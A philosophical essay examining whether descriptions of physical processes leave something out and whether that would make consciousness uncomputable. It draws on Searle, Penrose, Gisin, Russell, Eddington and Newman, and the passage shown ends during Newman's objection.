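# Whether physical processes exceed their descriptions, and whether that makes consciousness uncomputable

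## The claim, the argument and the terms it uses

A description of a fire does not burn, even if it omits no fact of chemistry and records the temperature, the gas flow and the concentration of fuel, oxygen and soot at every point and instant. Nobody disputes this, but the inference about minds that some philosophers and scientists draw from it is disputed. They hold that a computer deals only in descriptions, so running a program can no more produce consciousness than a written description of a fire can give off heat.

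*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) traces the idea that physical processes exceed their descriptions from Alfred Korzybski's 1933 dictum that the map is not the territory, through the philosopher John Searle's 1980 attack on computational theories of mind, to *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind. Two conclusions drawn from this idea are easy to confuse. The weaker, the *insufficiency claim*, is that running a program is not by itself enough for consciousness. The stronger, the *uncomputability claim*, is that no algorithm can reproduce what a conscious system does.

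### Consciousness, descriptions and algorithms

"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness. A system has it if there is "something it is like" to be that system, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. Examples of such experience are the taste of chocolate and the sting of a scraped knee. Intelligence and fluent speech are separate matters, since a system might conceivably have both without experiencing anything.

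A *description* is any representation of a process in words, equations, data or code. It can be complete only for a stated kind of fact. A description of a flame is complete for chemistry if every chemical fact about the flame follows from it, even if it omits who struck the match. A *simulation* is a run of a program whose states track the states of another process. *Instantiation* means being a real case of a process.

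An *algorithm* is a step-by-step mechanical procedure for getting from an input to an answer. In 1936 Alan Turing made this idea exact with what is now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite list, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state of the machine and the symbol being read, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. The machine stops when no rule applies. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can read the rule table of any other Turing machine from their own tape and carry it out. Ordinary computers are universal machines with finite memory instead of an endless tape.

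A function is *computable* if some Turing machine, started on any input, eventually stops with the right output on its tape. A number with infinitely many digits, such as pi, is computable if some Turing machine can calculate it to any requested precision.

Many well-defined functions are not computable. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. Running the program settles this only if it does stop. Suppose some algorithm H always gave the correct answer. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P, uses H to check whether P stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite, running forever if H's answer is yes and stopping if it is no. When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist. The function is still well defined,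 because a program given a particular input either stops or doesn't.

Two systems can compute the same function with different algorithms. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, illustrate this with bubble sort and merge sort, which sort the same list into the same order by different steps. A theory that ties consciousness to computation therefore has to specify whether consciousness depends on the outputs a system gives for each input or on the steps that produce them.

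### Computational functionalism

Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. Hilary Putnam brought it into philosophy in the 1960s. As Bishop and Nasuto reconstruct his argument, he started from similarities between Turing machines and minds. The same Turing machine can run on different hardware, and the same psychological state can occur in organisms with quite different bodies. Psychological states also seem to be defined by their roles, meaning what causes them and what they cause. A machine's rule table specifies such roles without mentioning any material. Putnam concluded that the best explanation of these similarities was that such tables specify psychological states too.

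*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes Putnam's 1967 version, which first assumes that all organisms capable of feeling pain are "Probabilistic Automata", machines whose rules set the probability of each possible next state. The paper restates the conclusion as the claim that being in pain is carrying out a particular computation. Putnam reached this conclusion by inference to the best explanation, not by proof, and had publicly abandoned it by 1988.

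The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose rejects the view but fairly explains its appeal. Penrose (1990) observes that a body's atoms are continually replaced while the person remains, so the pattern seems to matter more than the material. Any universal machine can also do the work of any other with suitable software, so the hardware seems irrelevant. Penrose then challenges this reasoning by asking whether, if the material is irrelevant, a printed copy of the algorithm might be conscious as it lies there.

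Functionalists generally answer no. Their claim concerns *implementation*, the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out, and a printout carries out no computation. In David Chalmers's version, which *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) cites as "organizational invariance", any two systems with the same fine-grained causal structure have the same conscious states. Ink on a page has the wrong causal structure, so functionalists can agree with their opponents that a description of a mind is not a mind.

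### The argument in six steps

Set out in full, the argument from the fire to the mind runs as follows.

1. No physical process is identical with any description of it.
2. So every description leaves out some feature of the process.
3. A computation reproduces only what a description contains.
4. Consciousness depends on a feature left out.
5. So running a program is not enough for consciousness.
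6. So consciousness is uncomputable.

Step (1) is hard to deny, but very little follows from it alone. Step (2) is a stronger claim, because a description can differ from what it describes without omitting any fact about it. A written account of a flame is not a flame, but it may include every chemical fact about the flame. Anyone who asserts (2) has to say what kind of fact the description omits.

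There is also a logical gap between (2) and (4). Even if every description leaves something out, it does not follow that there is one thing that every description leaves out, just as every book has a last page but no single page is the last page of every book. The argument depends mostly on step (4), which requires that there is such a thing and that consciousness depends on it.

Step (3) is less obvious than it sounds, because a running computer is a physical process rather than a text, and it has features, such as currents and waste heat, that its program never mentions. Read charitably, (3) is about what a machine has *merely because* it runs a given program, which can only be what all machines running that program have in common. On this reading (5) follows from (3) and (4), but it rules out less than it may seem to. Bishop and Nasuto, who defend (5), report a comparison by the philosopher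 Ron Chrisley. Driving a McLaren is not enough to win a Grand Prix, since the driver also needs skill and a pit crew, but this doesn't show that a McLaren can't win. Likewise, a computer might be conscious because of its program together with something else about it. Bishop and Nasuto accept this logic, but reply that the physical processes would then be entirely responsible for the consciousness.

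### Why the fifth step does not give the sixth

The fire is a counterexample to the last inference, from (5) to (6). A program that models combustion gives off none of the flame's heat, so running a program is not enough for fire. But no one concludes that fire is uncomputable, since the model may give the flame's temperature to as many decimal places as an engineer wants. Step (5) is about what comes into being when a program runs, whereas (6) is about whether any program could get the states and outputs right.

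The inference in the other direction is valid. If no algorithm can reproduce what *any* conscious system does, then nothing can be conscious merely by running a program, since an algorithm can reproduce what a program does. If the claim covers only human brains, some simpler kind of consciousness might still come from computation.

Penrose's book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) lists four positions that distinguish the two conclusions. *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995) quotes these positions, which are paraphrased below.

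| Position | What it holds | Step (5) | Step (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation evokes awareness | Denies | Denies |
| B | The brain's physical action produces awareness; a computer could simulate that action, but the simulation would not evoke awareness | Accepts | Denies |
| C | The right physical action evokes awareness, and no computer could even simulate that action properly | Accepts | Accepts |
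| D | No physical, computational or other scientific terms can explain awareness | Neutral | Neutral |

Functionalists hold position A, and Daniel Dennett is a prominent example. In the 2016 talk *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson described A as the default among computer scientists. He said they usually argue for it by asking when consciousness would disappear if chips that did the same job replaced someone's neurons one at a time.

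Searle (1995) belongs at B. In *The Mystery of Consciousness*, he rejects "Strong AI", the view that the mind is just a program, but accepts "Weak AI", the use of computers to simulate minds, just as they can simulate a storm without making anyone wet. Lerchner also fits B best. He treats computation as a description that depends on a mapmaker, and he accepts that AI can simulate consciousness but denies that it can instantiate it. Bishop and Nasuto are harder to place. They plainly accept (5), but they add towards the end that *if* consciousness has causal power over the physical world, no purely computational system could replicate everything a conscious human does, which leans towards C.

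Penrose holds C. Searle's side assumes that a brain can in principle be simulated because it is a physical system that follows precise mathematical laws. Penrose objects that something can be mathematically well defined without being computable, and the halting problem is an example. This does not settle whether the brain is uncomputable, and Penrose's argument that it is rests on Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof. In a later reply to critics, Penrose (1996) denies that computation could account even for the behaviour of a conscious brain, let alone its inner life.

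So Penrose, the best-known defender of C, does not use the six-step argument. He argues for uncomputability first and infers insufficiency from it. He says Searle's independent case for insufficiency is quite persuasive for simple programs but by no means conclusive for very complicated ones. Citing Penrose therefore does not support the step from (5) to (6).

The *physical Church–Turing thesis* separates B from C. It states that a Turing machine can compute whatever a physical system does, to any required precision. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) warns against confusing it with the mathematical Church–Turing thesis, which concerns only what counts as a method of calculation and has no consequences for brains. The physical thesis is a much stronger claim about nature, and no theorem proves or disproves it.

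Position D answers a different question from the other three. Chalmers separates what it takes to *simulate* a brain's physical action, to *evoke* awareness and to *explain* awareness. Step (6) is about simulating, step (5) is about evoking, and D is only about explaining. Chalmers himself combines A with D: he holds that the right computation would give rise to consciousness, though neither a computational nor a physical account would explain why. This combination is a problem for the six steps because a person can agree that every description of a brain leaves experience unexplained and still hold that running the right program produces experience. If (2) and (4) describe only a gap in explanation, (5) does not follow.

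Uncomputability would not close that gap either. Aaronson, who accepts the physical Church–Turing thesis, remarks that a device able to solve the halting problem seems just as "robotic" as a Turing machine, and he makes the same complaint in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Such a device would only have more computing power. A defender of C can answer that it was never meant as the whole explanation, but then something else has to explain the rest.

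### The many meanings of "consciousness is not computation"

Campero and colleagues sort fourteen objections to consciousness in digital computers along two scales. The first is the level at which the objection applies, using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: which outputs the system gives for which inputs, what algorithm it uses, and how it is physically made. The second is the objection's force, which ranges from degree 1 to degree 3. Under a degree 1 objection, consciousness depends on something besides computation, but a digital machine could still be conscious. Under a degree 2 objection, the organisation that consciousness requires is possible in a digital machine but hard to achieve, and under a degree 3 objection it is impossible.

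| Level | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | (none) | Consciousness would take impossibly long to compute | Gödel's theorem; chaotic coupling of brain, body and world |
| Algorithm | Machine architecture; real time matters | Representations need a user | Only analogue processing will do |
| Physical make-up | Computation depends on what might have happened, experience only on what does; self-producing life; quantum properties | Biological complexity | Integrated causal structure; splitting one computer into two; electromagnetic fields |

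Only two of the fourteen, the pair at the top right, are outright claims that consciousness is uncomputable. Someone who holds that experience needs a living body, or an electromagnetic field of a certain shape, may still think a computer could calculate every detail of it. The analogue objection is borderline. Brains use continuous quantities, such as the exact timing of a nerve impulse, but Campero and colleagues consider it an open question whether this lets brains compute anything that digital machines cannot.

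One name can also cover several objections. "Enactivism", the family of views that ground the mind in an organism's interactions with its surroundings, can mean that those interactions are uncomputable, that they amount to analogue computation, or that only a living thing can be conscious. Each reading belongs at a different level. Penrose appears in two cells, for Gödel's theorem and for quantum processes in neurons. Rejecting digital consciousness also doesn't require rejecting functionalism, since a functionalist who thinks the relevant computation is analogue will deny that a digital machine can be conscious. An opponent of functionalism may allow that it can, if it has the right hardware.

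The six-step argument changes position on this grid partway through. Up to step (5), it concerns the physical make-up of a process, and its force is of degree 1, because a computer might happen to have the missing feature. Step (6) is a claim about inputs and outputs, with a force of degree 3. To get from (5) to (6), the argument needs an unlisted premise that the missing feature changes what the system does, and that no algorithm could match the change. Bishop and Nasuto's suggestion that consciousness has causal power would supply the first half of that premise but not the second, since a feature can have effects and still obey computable laws, as a planet's mass does.

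## What it means for a process to exceed its description

People usually quote only half of Korzybski's dictum about the map and the territory, the slogan behind step (1). In *Science and Sanity* (1933), Korzybski added that a map, "if correct", has "a similar structure to the territory", which is why maps are useful. If a correct map shows Dresden between Paris and Warsaw, then Dresden lies between them. Mapping as Process' *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, a map scholar's history of the metaphor, traces the explicit claim that a map leaves things out to a later populariser, S. I. Hayakawa. Hayakawa's 1939 version also dropped the remark about similar structure. Steps (1) and (2) therefore come from different authors, though Bishop and Nasuto credit Korzybski with both.

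Mathematics has clear cases where (1) holds and (2) fails. For example, a square has four quarter-turns, counting the turn that leaves it where it was. A table with sixteen entries gives the result of doing any two turns in succession, and every fact about how the turns combine follows from it. But the table isn't the group of turns, because swapping two of the labels changes the table and leaves the group the same. In *Defining the mathematical family tree with a minimal programming language*, Tegmark (2026) uses examples like this to distinguish descriptions from the things they describe, in mathematics as well as in physics. On his account, mathematical theories describe their structures exactly, while physical theories describe physical systems only approximately. So (2) may well be true of physics, but the reason has to come from physics.

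Korzybski borrowed one argument about completeness from the philosopher Josiah Royce, who in 1899 imagined a perfectly exact map of a country, drawn inside that country. The map would have to include a map of itself, which would include a further map, and so on without end, so no one could draw it. But this difficulty arises only for a description that lies inside what it describes and has to cover itself too. A description of a brain stored on a disk doesn't have to include the disk, because the disk isn't part of the brain.

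### Complete about what?

An exact definition of completeness has to specify a level and a precision as well as a kind of fact. The *level* is the set of quantities that the description uses. A description is complete if facts of that kind follow from it at that level, to that precision. The written record of a chess game is complete for the positions on the board, which follow from it exactly. It omits how long the players thought and what the pieces weigh.

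Bishop and Nasuto discuss the philosopher Luciano Floridi's theory of "levels of abstraction". Each level selects some observable quantities and leaves out the rest. Floridi regards this as a sound method that doesn't commit anyone to a view about what ultimately exists.

Unless someone fixes the kind of fact, the level and the precision, step (2) is too easy to prove. Given any description, one can pick a finer level and point out what is missing there. A version worth arguing about would name a kind of fact for which no description is complete, however fine its level. People who say that a process "exceeds" its description may have any of four things in mind:

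- **(a) Non-identity.** The process is not a sentence, an equation or a data file.
- **(b) Omitted detail.** Every working model averages, idealises and leaves things out.
- **(c) Concreteness.** The process exists and acts, whereas the same description could exist without any such process.
- **(d) Inexpressible fact.** There is a kind of fact about the process that no physical description could state.

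Non-identity is only step (1). It is close to undeniable, but it doesn't support step (2), as the table of quarter-turns shows. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), a functionalist paper, grants that neither a static description of a brain nor a movie of one is conscious, but denies that this implies anything about a working artificial system. Non-identity is compatible even with the view that the physical world *is* a mathematical structure, which Tegmark has explored elsewhere, because a structure is not the text that specifies it.

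### One pendulum, four descriptions

Omitted detail is easiest to judge when someone has measured it. In *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, Lima and Arun hung a 400-gram lead cylinder from 1.5 metres of cotton sewing thread and timed its swings electronically.

The textbook description starts from the fact that gravity pulls the bob back in proportion to the sine of its angle θ from the vertical. For small angles sin θ is nearly equal to θ, so textbooks replace one with the other:

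$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} + \frac{g}{L}\,\theta = 0, \qquad T_0 = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *L* is the length of the thread and $T_0$ is the time for one full swing. For this pendulum $T_0$ is about 2.46 seconds, however wide the swing. The error is less than 0.1% for swings of up to 7° from the vertical, about 0.5% at 16°, and 15.3% at 90°, where a frictionless pendulum of this length would take 2.90 seconds.

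Putting the sine back removes this error. The exact period is then

$$T = 4\sqrt{L/g}\int_0^{\pi/2}\frac{d\varphi}{\sqrt{1-\sin^2(\theta_0/2)\,\sin^2\varphi}}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the angle of release. No elementary formula equals this integral, but a computer can evaluate it to any accuracy. There are also good short cuts. A correction that Bernoulli found in 1749, multiplying $T_0$ by $1+\theta_0^2/16$ with the angle in radians, keeps the error under 0.1% up to 41°. Lima and Arun's own formula does so up to 74°.

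Both equations describe a pendulum that never stops. The usual remedy is to add a friction term, $q\,d\theta/dt$, proportional to the bob's speed. Small swings then shrink in proportion to $e^{-qt/2}$, and the lost energy typically leaves as heat, as Durham University's *Harmonic motion* notes. Without that term, the predicted angle is eventually wrong by the whole width of the swing. Adding it improves the description but doesn't make it fully right. In *Nonlinear Damping of the 'Linear' Pendulum*, Peters (2003) found that typical pendulums are far from the textbook equation and that describing them requires nonlinear damping terms. Lima and Arun mostly dealt with friction by making the pendulum more like the equation, which took much of their labour. They chose lead because it is dense, a narrow cylinder because it meets less air, and cotton because nylon stretched and set off vibrations.

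The friction term is itself an average over the impacts of air molecules and the rubbing of fibres in the thread. The energy that disappears from the equation remains in the room as the motion of atoms. An atomic description would have to track about 10²⁴ of them in the lead alone. The smooth friction term omits, among other things, a slight random jitter that occurs because the molecules don't strike evenly. Statistical mechanics puts its typical size at $\sqrt{k_BT/mgL}$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, *T* here is the temperature and *m* is the mass of the bob. At room temperature this is roughly 3 × 10⁻¹¹ radians, which moves the bob by 0.04 nanometres, less than the width of an atom.

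Physicists have identified each of these omissions and quantified most of them, and in each case they corrected the omission with another description. So the pendulum example supports step (2) for the models in use, and Tegmark cites the physicist Steven Weinberg's view that all of today's physical theories are probably approximations to something deeper. But the example gives no reason to think that some particular feature of the pendulum escapes every model.

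Lerchner's example of the artificial heart has the same limitation. A mechanical heart pumps blood but doesn't release the hormone ANP as a living heart does, and Lerchner reports that patients often have subtle deficits as a result. Lerchner takes this to show that the device realises only a coarse map of the organ. But we can describe what is missing, as Lerchner does, and an engineer could try to add it.

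### Models that contain too much

Sanchez Dorado's *Abstraction as Strategy* distinguishes abstraction from idealisation. An abstract model is incomplete. The pendulum equation, for example, has no term for the colour of the thread and doesn't need one. An idealised model is partly false, because it assumes, for instance, that the thread has no mass or the air has no drag. Idealisation can therefore give a model features that the process lacks, and the physicist Nicolas Gisin thinks classical physics does this on a vast scale.

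Classical mechanics represents a position by a real number, with infinitely many digits after the point. Gisin (2018), in *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics*, asks whether all those digits correspond to anything. For an ideal pendulum they hardly matter, since an error in the starting angle stays about as small as it began. Most systems are chaotic, however, and Gisin uses a toy example of one. A point lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and its position in binary is $0.b_1b_2b_3\ldots$ At each step the position doubles, and any whole number drops off. In binary this just shifts every digit one place to the left:

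$$0.b_1b_2b_3b_4\ldots \;\rightarrow\; 0.b_2b_3b_4\ldots$$

Whether the point is in the left or right half depends only on the leading digit, so after a billion steps it depends on roughly the billionth digit of the starting number. According to Tegmark, the best relative precision of any measurement so far is about one part in 10²², or about 73 binary digits. If the point moves once every microsecond, as Gisin supposes, its location depends within about 73 microseconds on digits beyond the precision of any measurement yet made.

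Gisin argues that those digits don't exist. Almost all real numbers contain infinite information, because no finite program generates their digits (√2 and pi are among the exceptions). A finite volume can hold only finite information, because every stored bit takes up some space and energy, and enough energy in one place makes a black hole. So the position of a marble's centre of mass within a cubic centimetre of space cannot be a real number. Gisin keeps the classical equations but starts them from numbers with finite information. The predictions stay the same, but the future of a chaotic system is no longer fixed. *Superluminal Transformations and Indeterminism* (2026) explains that determinism requires both equations with unique solutions and infinitely precise starting conditions, and that Gisin gives up only the infinite precision.

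*Naturalistic intuitionism for physics* (2025) contains an exact version of this idea. Each binary digit of a physical quantity has a propensity $q_j$, a physical tendency to turn out as 1. The digit is settled if its propensity is 0 or 1, and entirely open if it is ½. The digit's information is $1-H(q_j)$, where *H* is the entropy, which is 0 for a settled digit and 1 for a fair coin toss. The total information over all digits must be finite, and beyond some digit every propensity is ½.

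One problem with the proposal is that, as Gisin concedes, classical physics offers no natural place for the settled digits to end. Another is explaining how open digits become settled. *From Quantum Cryptography to Intuitionism and beyond* (2026) points out that a small initial indeterminacy in a gas would spread until even the temperature had no definite value. To avoid this, the paper assumes that nature keeps producing new information, though only a finite amount in a finite time.

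Kwok (2020), in *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?*, objects that Gisin's argument confuses a quantity with the number that represents it. A pencil's length may be √2 in one unit and a different number in another, so it would be odd to suppose that any of these numbers is inside the pencil. Determinism needs only a definite physical state, which real numbers can represent. Korzybski's distinction between map and territory therefore applies to Gisin's own argument, since the infinite digits may belong only to the map.

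The remark about units doesn't settle the matter, because the marble's distance from one wall, as a fraction of the box's width, is the same in every unit and will typically still have endless digits. Kwok's distinction is harder to dismiss, but as Kwok admits, it leaves open how much information a length has apart from any number. *Superluminal Transformations and Indeterminism* locates information in the distinct states a physical system can be in. By that definition, a continuous length contains infinite information if two lengths that differ only in the billionth digit are distinct states, which is the point in dispute. *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021), which sets out a version of Gisin's argument, considers some of the other common physical arguments against real numbers incorrect or at least incomplete.

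The outcome matters for step (2). If Gisin is right, the state of a marble at a given moment holds finite information, so a finite description could in principle be complete. It would omit nothing about the marble's present, though it would not determine its future. If the standard picture is right, a typical state takes infinitely many digits to specify, so any finite text must omit some of them, though it can supply as many as anyone asks for. The best physical case for unavoidable omission therefore depends on nature being continuous, and Lerchner assumes that it is, calling physical reality "inherently continuous". Tegmark notes that there is no solid experimental evidence of anything infinite in physics, but also that nobody yet has a fully workable theory without the continuum.

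### Not knowing and not being there

Suppose two physicists agree that nobody will ever report the billionth digit of the marble's position. One thinks the digit exists but can't be found out. This is an *epistemic limit*, a limit on what anyone can know, prove or predict. The other agrees with Gisin that the digit doesn't exist yet, which is an *ontological limit*, a limit set by what exists or happens. In a passage Kwok quotes, Del Santo and Gisin divide the classical assumption of "infinite precision" the same way. The ontological part is that every quantity has an actual value with all its digits determined, and the epistemological part is that one could come to know arbitrarily many of those digits.

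Classical mechanics and Gisin's alternative make the same predictions, so testing those predictions can't show which is right. Not knowing the digit is not evidence for or against its existence. The same caution applies to undecidability and unpredictability, which are first of all limits on what can be proved and predicted.

It also applies to the claim that modelling can never exhaust reality, which *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024) makes about all mathematical models, including computational models of the brain. The paper argues, on Kantian grounds, that no model will give an "exhaustive" description of anything, physical or biological, because human beings always experience the world from a finite perspective and the brains that produce our models have physical limits.

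This is an argument about modellers. If it works, it supports the claim that descriptions will always omit some detail, because the creatures who make them are finite. It doesn't bear on concreteness, and it gives no reason to think there are facts that physical language could not express. It also applies to a pendulum as much as to a brain, so it cannot by itself show that consciousness is a special case. Farisco and colleagues don't use it to show that. They allow that higher-level descriptions may be enough to reproduce some properties of a brain without all the lower-level detail, and they do not rule out an artificial consciousness quite unlike the human kind.

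Erden, in *Models, maps and metaphors*, also draws on Kant, and goes further. Models, like maps, depend on their scale and on what someone chose to include. Gold is yellow and inert in a ring but can be red and chemically active at the scale of nanometres, and neither account replaces the other. Erden sees no reason to expect any model of nature, or of the brain, ever to be final. These examples again support the claim that descriptions omit detail. The Kantian part of the argument concerns things as they are apart from all possible experience, which Kant held to be unknowable. Someone who accepts this can say that something lies beyond every description, but can't say what it is. But step (4) requires knowing that consciousness depends on what the description leaves out.

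### Existence, and facts that physics cannot state

The best-known expression of concreteness is in Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* (1988). Hawking wrote that even a complete unified theory would be only rules and equations, and asked what "breathes fire into the equations" and makes a universe for them to describe. He was asking why anything exists at all. Qualia Computing's *The fire that breathes reality into the equations of physics* quotes the passage and answers that the fire is consciousness, but nothing in Hawking's question suggests that answer.

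It isn't obvious that a description leaves out existence. Kant observed that a hundred real coins contain no more than a hundred imagined ones, except that the real ones exist. A true description that begins "there is a pendulum" includes the pendulum's existence. The text doesn't swing, but this only shows again that a description is not the thing it describes. Those who think concrete existence involves something more usually hold that whatever exists must have an intrinsic nature, something it is in itself apart from its relations and effects. That claim needs a separate argument.

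Concreteness also doesn't set brains apart, because a running computer exists and acts as much as a brain does. A critic may reply that the computer is concrete in the way chips are, not in the way neurons are. That is true, but the argument then depends on the difference between chips and neurons rather than on concreteness, and much of that difference is ordinary physics and chemistry that a description can state.

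An inexpressible fact would be enough for step (2), at least for physical descriptions. ("This tastes of chocolate" is also a description, and perhaps a good one.) This reading also needs the most support, and writers sometimes move to it from omitted detail without an argument. University of Basel's *The Space Outside the Models*, a teaching page, first says that computational models "simplify, and may therefore leave out something essential". It later reports the phenomenologists' view that experience has a felt quality that no account of representations or computations can capture. More detail will help if a model is too simple, but not if physical language cannot express the felt quality of experience. The shortcomings of ordinary models are no evidence of such a limit, because physicists could state every one of them in physical terms.

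## Whether physics describes only structure

The best-known argument for such a limit is from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), he argued that physics reveals how events are arranged and how they change, but never their *intrinsic nature*, or what they are in themselves. If he was right, step (2) is true of every physical description, however detailed.

### Russell's argument from perception

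Russell defined two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired off so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other, and vice versa. A gramophone record, for example, has the same structure as the music it plays, although its groove does not resemble sound.

Russell argues that all evidence for physics ultimately consists of perceptions. For example, astronomers trust their theory of eclipses because people see eclipses when the theory predicts them. He then assumes that perceptions are effects of events that may not themselves be perceptions, and that different effects have different causes. If someone hears two notes of different pitch, the two stimuli must therefore differ. A physicist can infer that the stimuli form a series corresponding to the series of pitches, but not what varies along that series. Russell concludes that we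 can validly infer only structure from perception, and he recommends agnosticism about the physical world "as regards all but its mathematical properties".

Even the structure is only partly recoverable from perception. Two glasses of water may look exactly alike although one causes typhoid, so similar perceptions don't guarantee similar causes.

Consciousness enters the argument through the one exception Russell allowed, our own perceptions. He located events in space by their causes and effects, which puts a perception inside the perceiver's head, among other brain events. A perception is then a physical event whose quality the perceiver knows directly. Russell saw no reason in physics to think that events outside our heads are very different in quality from perceptions, but also no proof that they are similar, and he did not conclude that everything is mental.

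The argument so far shows that if physical events have an intrinsic nature, nobody can infer it from perception. It doesn't show that they have one, which step (2) requires.

### Eddington's elephant

The astronomer Arthur Eddington reached a similar view in *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928) by looking at how physicists define their quantities. He considers an exam question about an elephant sliding down a grassy hillside. In the calculation, the elephant becomes a mass of two tons, which is the reading of a weighing machine. The hillside becomes an angle of 60°, which is the reading of a plumb line against a protractor, and the soft turf becomes a coefficient of friction. The answer, the time of descent, is a reading on a watch. Eddington argues that a calculation using only readings can produce only more readings.

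The definitions also never lead out of physics. In Einstein's theory, physicists define gravitation in terms of potentials, which they calculate from intervals measured with rulers and clocks. Rulers and clocks are made of matter, which physicists describe by its mass, momentum and stress, and they calculate these from the potentials. Eddington compares anyone who follows this circle to a kitten chasing its tail. He also suggests that atomic physics would lose nothing if it were rewritten in the nonsense words of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" with the numbers unchanged, as in "Eight slithy toves gyre and gimble in the oxygen wabe", and seven in nitrogen.

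Eddington thought the readings must belong to some unknown background. We have other access to that background only in our own brains, where it turns out to be conscious. He found it "rather silly" to assume that the background is something incompatible with thought and then to wonder where thought comes from. This is an effective reply to someone who thinks atoms could not make up a thinking thing, because that person must then say what they know about atoms that rules it out. It is much weaker as evidence about the rest of nature, because it generalises from a single case to everything. Eddington was fairly cautious here, and expected the background elsewhere to be "continuous with" what he found in himself, but not always to be conscious.

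### Consciousness as the nature left over

The modern version of the proposal is *Russellian monism*, a name that Chalmers introduced in 1997. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* breaks it into three claims. The first is that physics describes the world only in terms of structure and change. The second is that intrinsic natures, which philosophers often call "quiddities", underlie that structure. The third is that those natures are relevant to consciousness, perhaps because experiences consist of them.

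Russellian monism thus supplies what step (4) needs, at least for physical descriptions: a single omitted feature on which consciousness depends.

The philosopher Derk Pereboom claims that physics reveals no *absolutely* intrinsic properties, meaning properties that don't depend on relations at all, even relations among a thing's own parts. He uses this distinction, which goes back to Leibniz and Kant, to answer the objection that physicists can describe a ball's roundness, which seems intrinsic to the ball. Roundness is intrinsic only in a relative sense, because it depends on the distances between the ball's parts.

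Hiddleston (2019), in *Dispositional and Categorical Properties, and Russellian Monism*, quotes Pereboom's version of the usual reason for believing in non-structural properties. The basic properties in physics are dispositions, or tendencies to produce certain effects. An electron's charge is a tendency to attract some particles and repel others. Many people find it intuitive that something further must account for a tendency, as a ball's shape accounts for its tendency to roll. But the ball's shape is itself a structural property by Pereboom's own account, so the example shows one describable property explaining another, not that the explanations must end in something indescribable.

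Russellian monists disagree about what the hidden natures are. Galen Strawson holds that some form of experience underlies all the basic dispositions of matter, a form of *panpsychism*. An electron's experience, if it has one, need not resemble anything human. Philip Goff attributes the basic experience to the cosmos as a whole. Chalmers has also explored "protophenomenal" properties, which involve no experience individually but together constitute experience when arranged in the right way. Others think the natures are physical and propose candidates such as solidity in Locke's sense, the property that prevents bodies from occupying the same place.

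The view is attractive mainly because it addresses two problems with one posit. It gives physical structure something to be the structure of, and it gives consciousness a place in the causal order, because the natures that make up experience also cause physical events.

The view also offers a response to Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who learns the complete physical truth about colour vision in a black-and-white room. When she finally sees something red, she seems to learn a new truth. Russell had made much the same point in 1927 when he argued that a blind man could know the whole of physics and still lack something that sighted people know. Jackson originally used Mary's case to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. A Russellian monist can reply that her books described only structure, and that what she learns may be a physical fact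 about the intrinsic nature of events in her brain.

Both cases show that seeing provides knowledge that books don't, but they don't clearly show that this is knowledge of a further *fact*. A traveller who has memorised an atlas and then wakes up in Lisbon may learn "I am here", even though no feature of Lisbon was missing from the atlas. Mary might likewise gain a new way of grasping a fact that was already in her books. Many physicalists hold this view, and if they are right, Mary's case doesn't support step (2).

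Russellian monism has an unsolved difficulty called the *combination problem*. It is hard to see how tiny natures could add up to a person's experience of blue. William James objected in 1890 that any group of minds could apparently exist without making up a further mind. One reply is that introspection may not reveal an experience's ingredients, since a taste can seem simple while being a blend of sweet, sour and salty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this shows at most that introspection doesn't rule out combination. The reply doesn't explain how combination would work. Chalmers has said that a reasonable solution, which he admits the view still lacks, would immediately make it the most promising answer to the mind–body problem.

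### Newman's objection

In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, the mathematician Max Newman (1928) showed that Russell's central claim, taken strictly, has almost no content. If we knew only the structure of the world, we would not know which relation links the events of nature. We would know only that *some* relation links them and that it has a certain structure.

Suppose physicists discover that a small part of the world contains four events, and that an unknown relation *R* arranges them in a chain, a→b→c→d. So *R* holds from a to b, from b to c and from c to d, and between no other pairs:

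$$R=\{(a,b),\,(b,c),\,(c,d)\}$$

Any four things, such as a spoon, the Moon, a cat and Lake Geneva, can be matched with a, b, c and d in that order. Let *S* be the relation that holds from the spoon to the Moon, from the Moon to the cat, from the cat to Lake Geneva, and nowhere else. Russell defines a relation as the collection of pairs (or longer groupings) that fit some condition, and being one of the three pairs just listed is a condition. So *S* is a relation, and it has the same structure as *R*.

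The same recipe works for any structure. Take a structure with *n* places and a relation *R* between them, and any collection *A* with *n* members. Choose a one-to-one pairing *f* that assigns a member of *A* to each place. Then define

$$S=\{(f(x),f(y)) : (x,y)\in R\}$$

By construction, *S* gives *A* the required structure. The proof uses no information about the members of *A* except how many there are.

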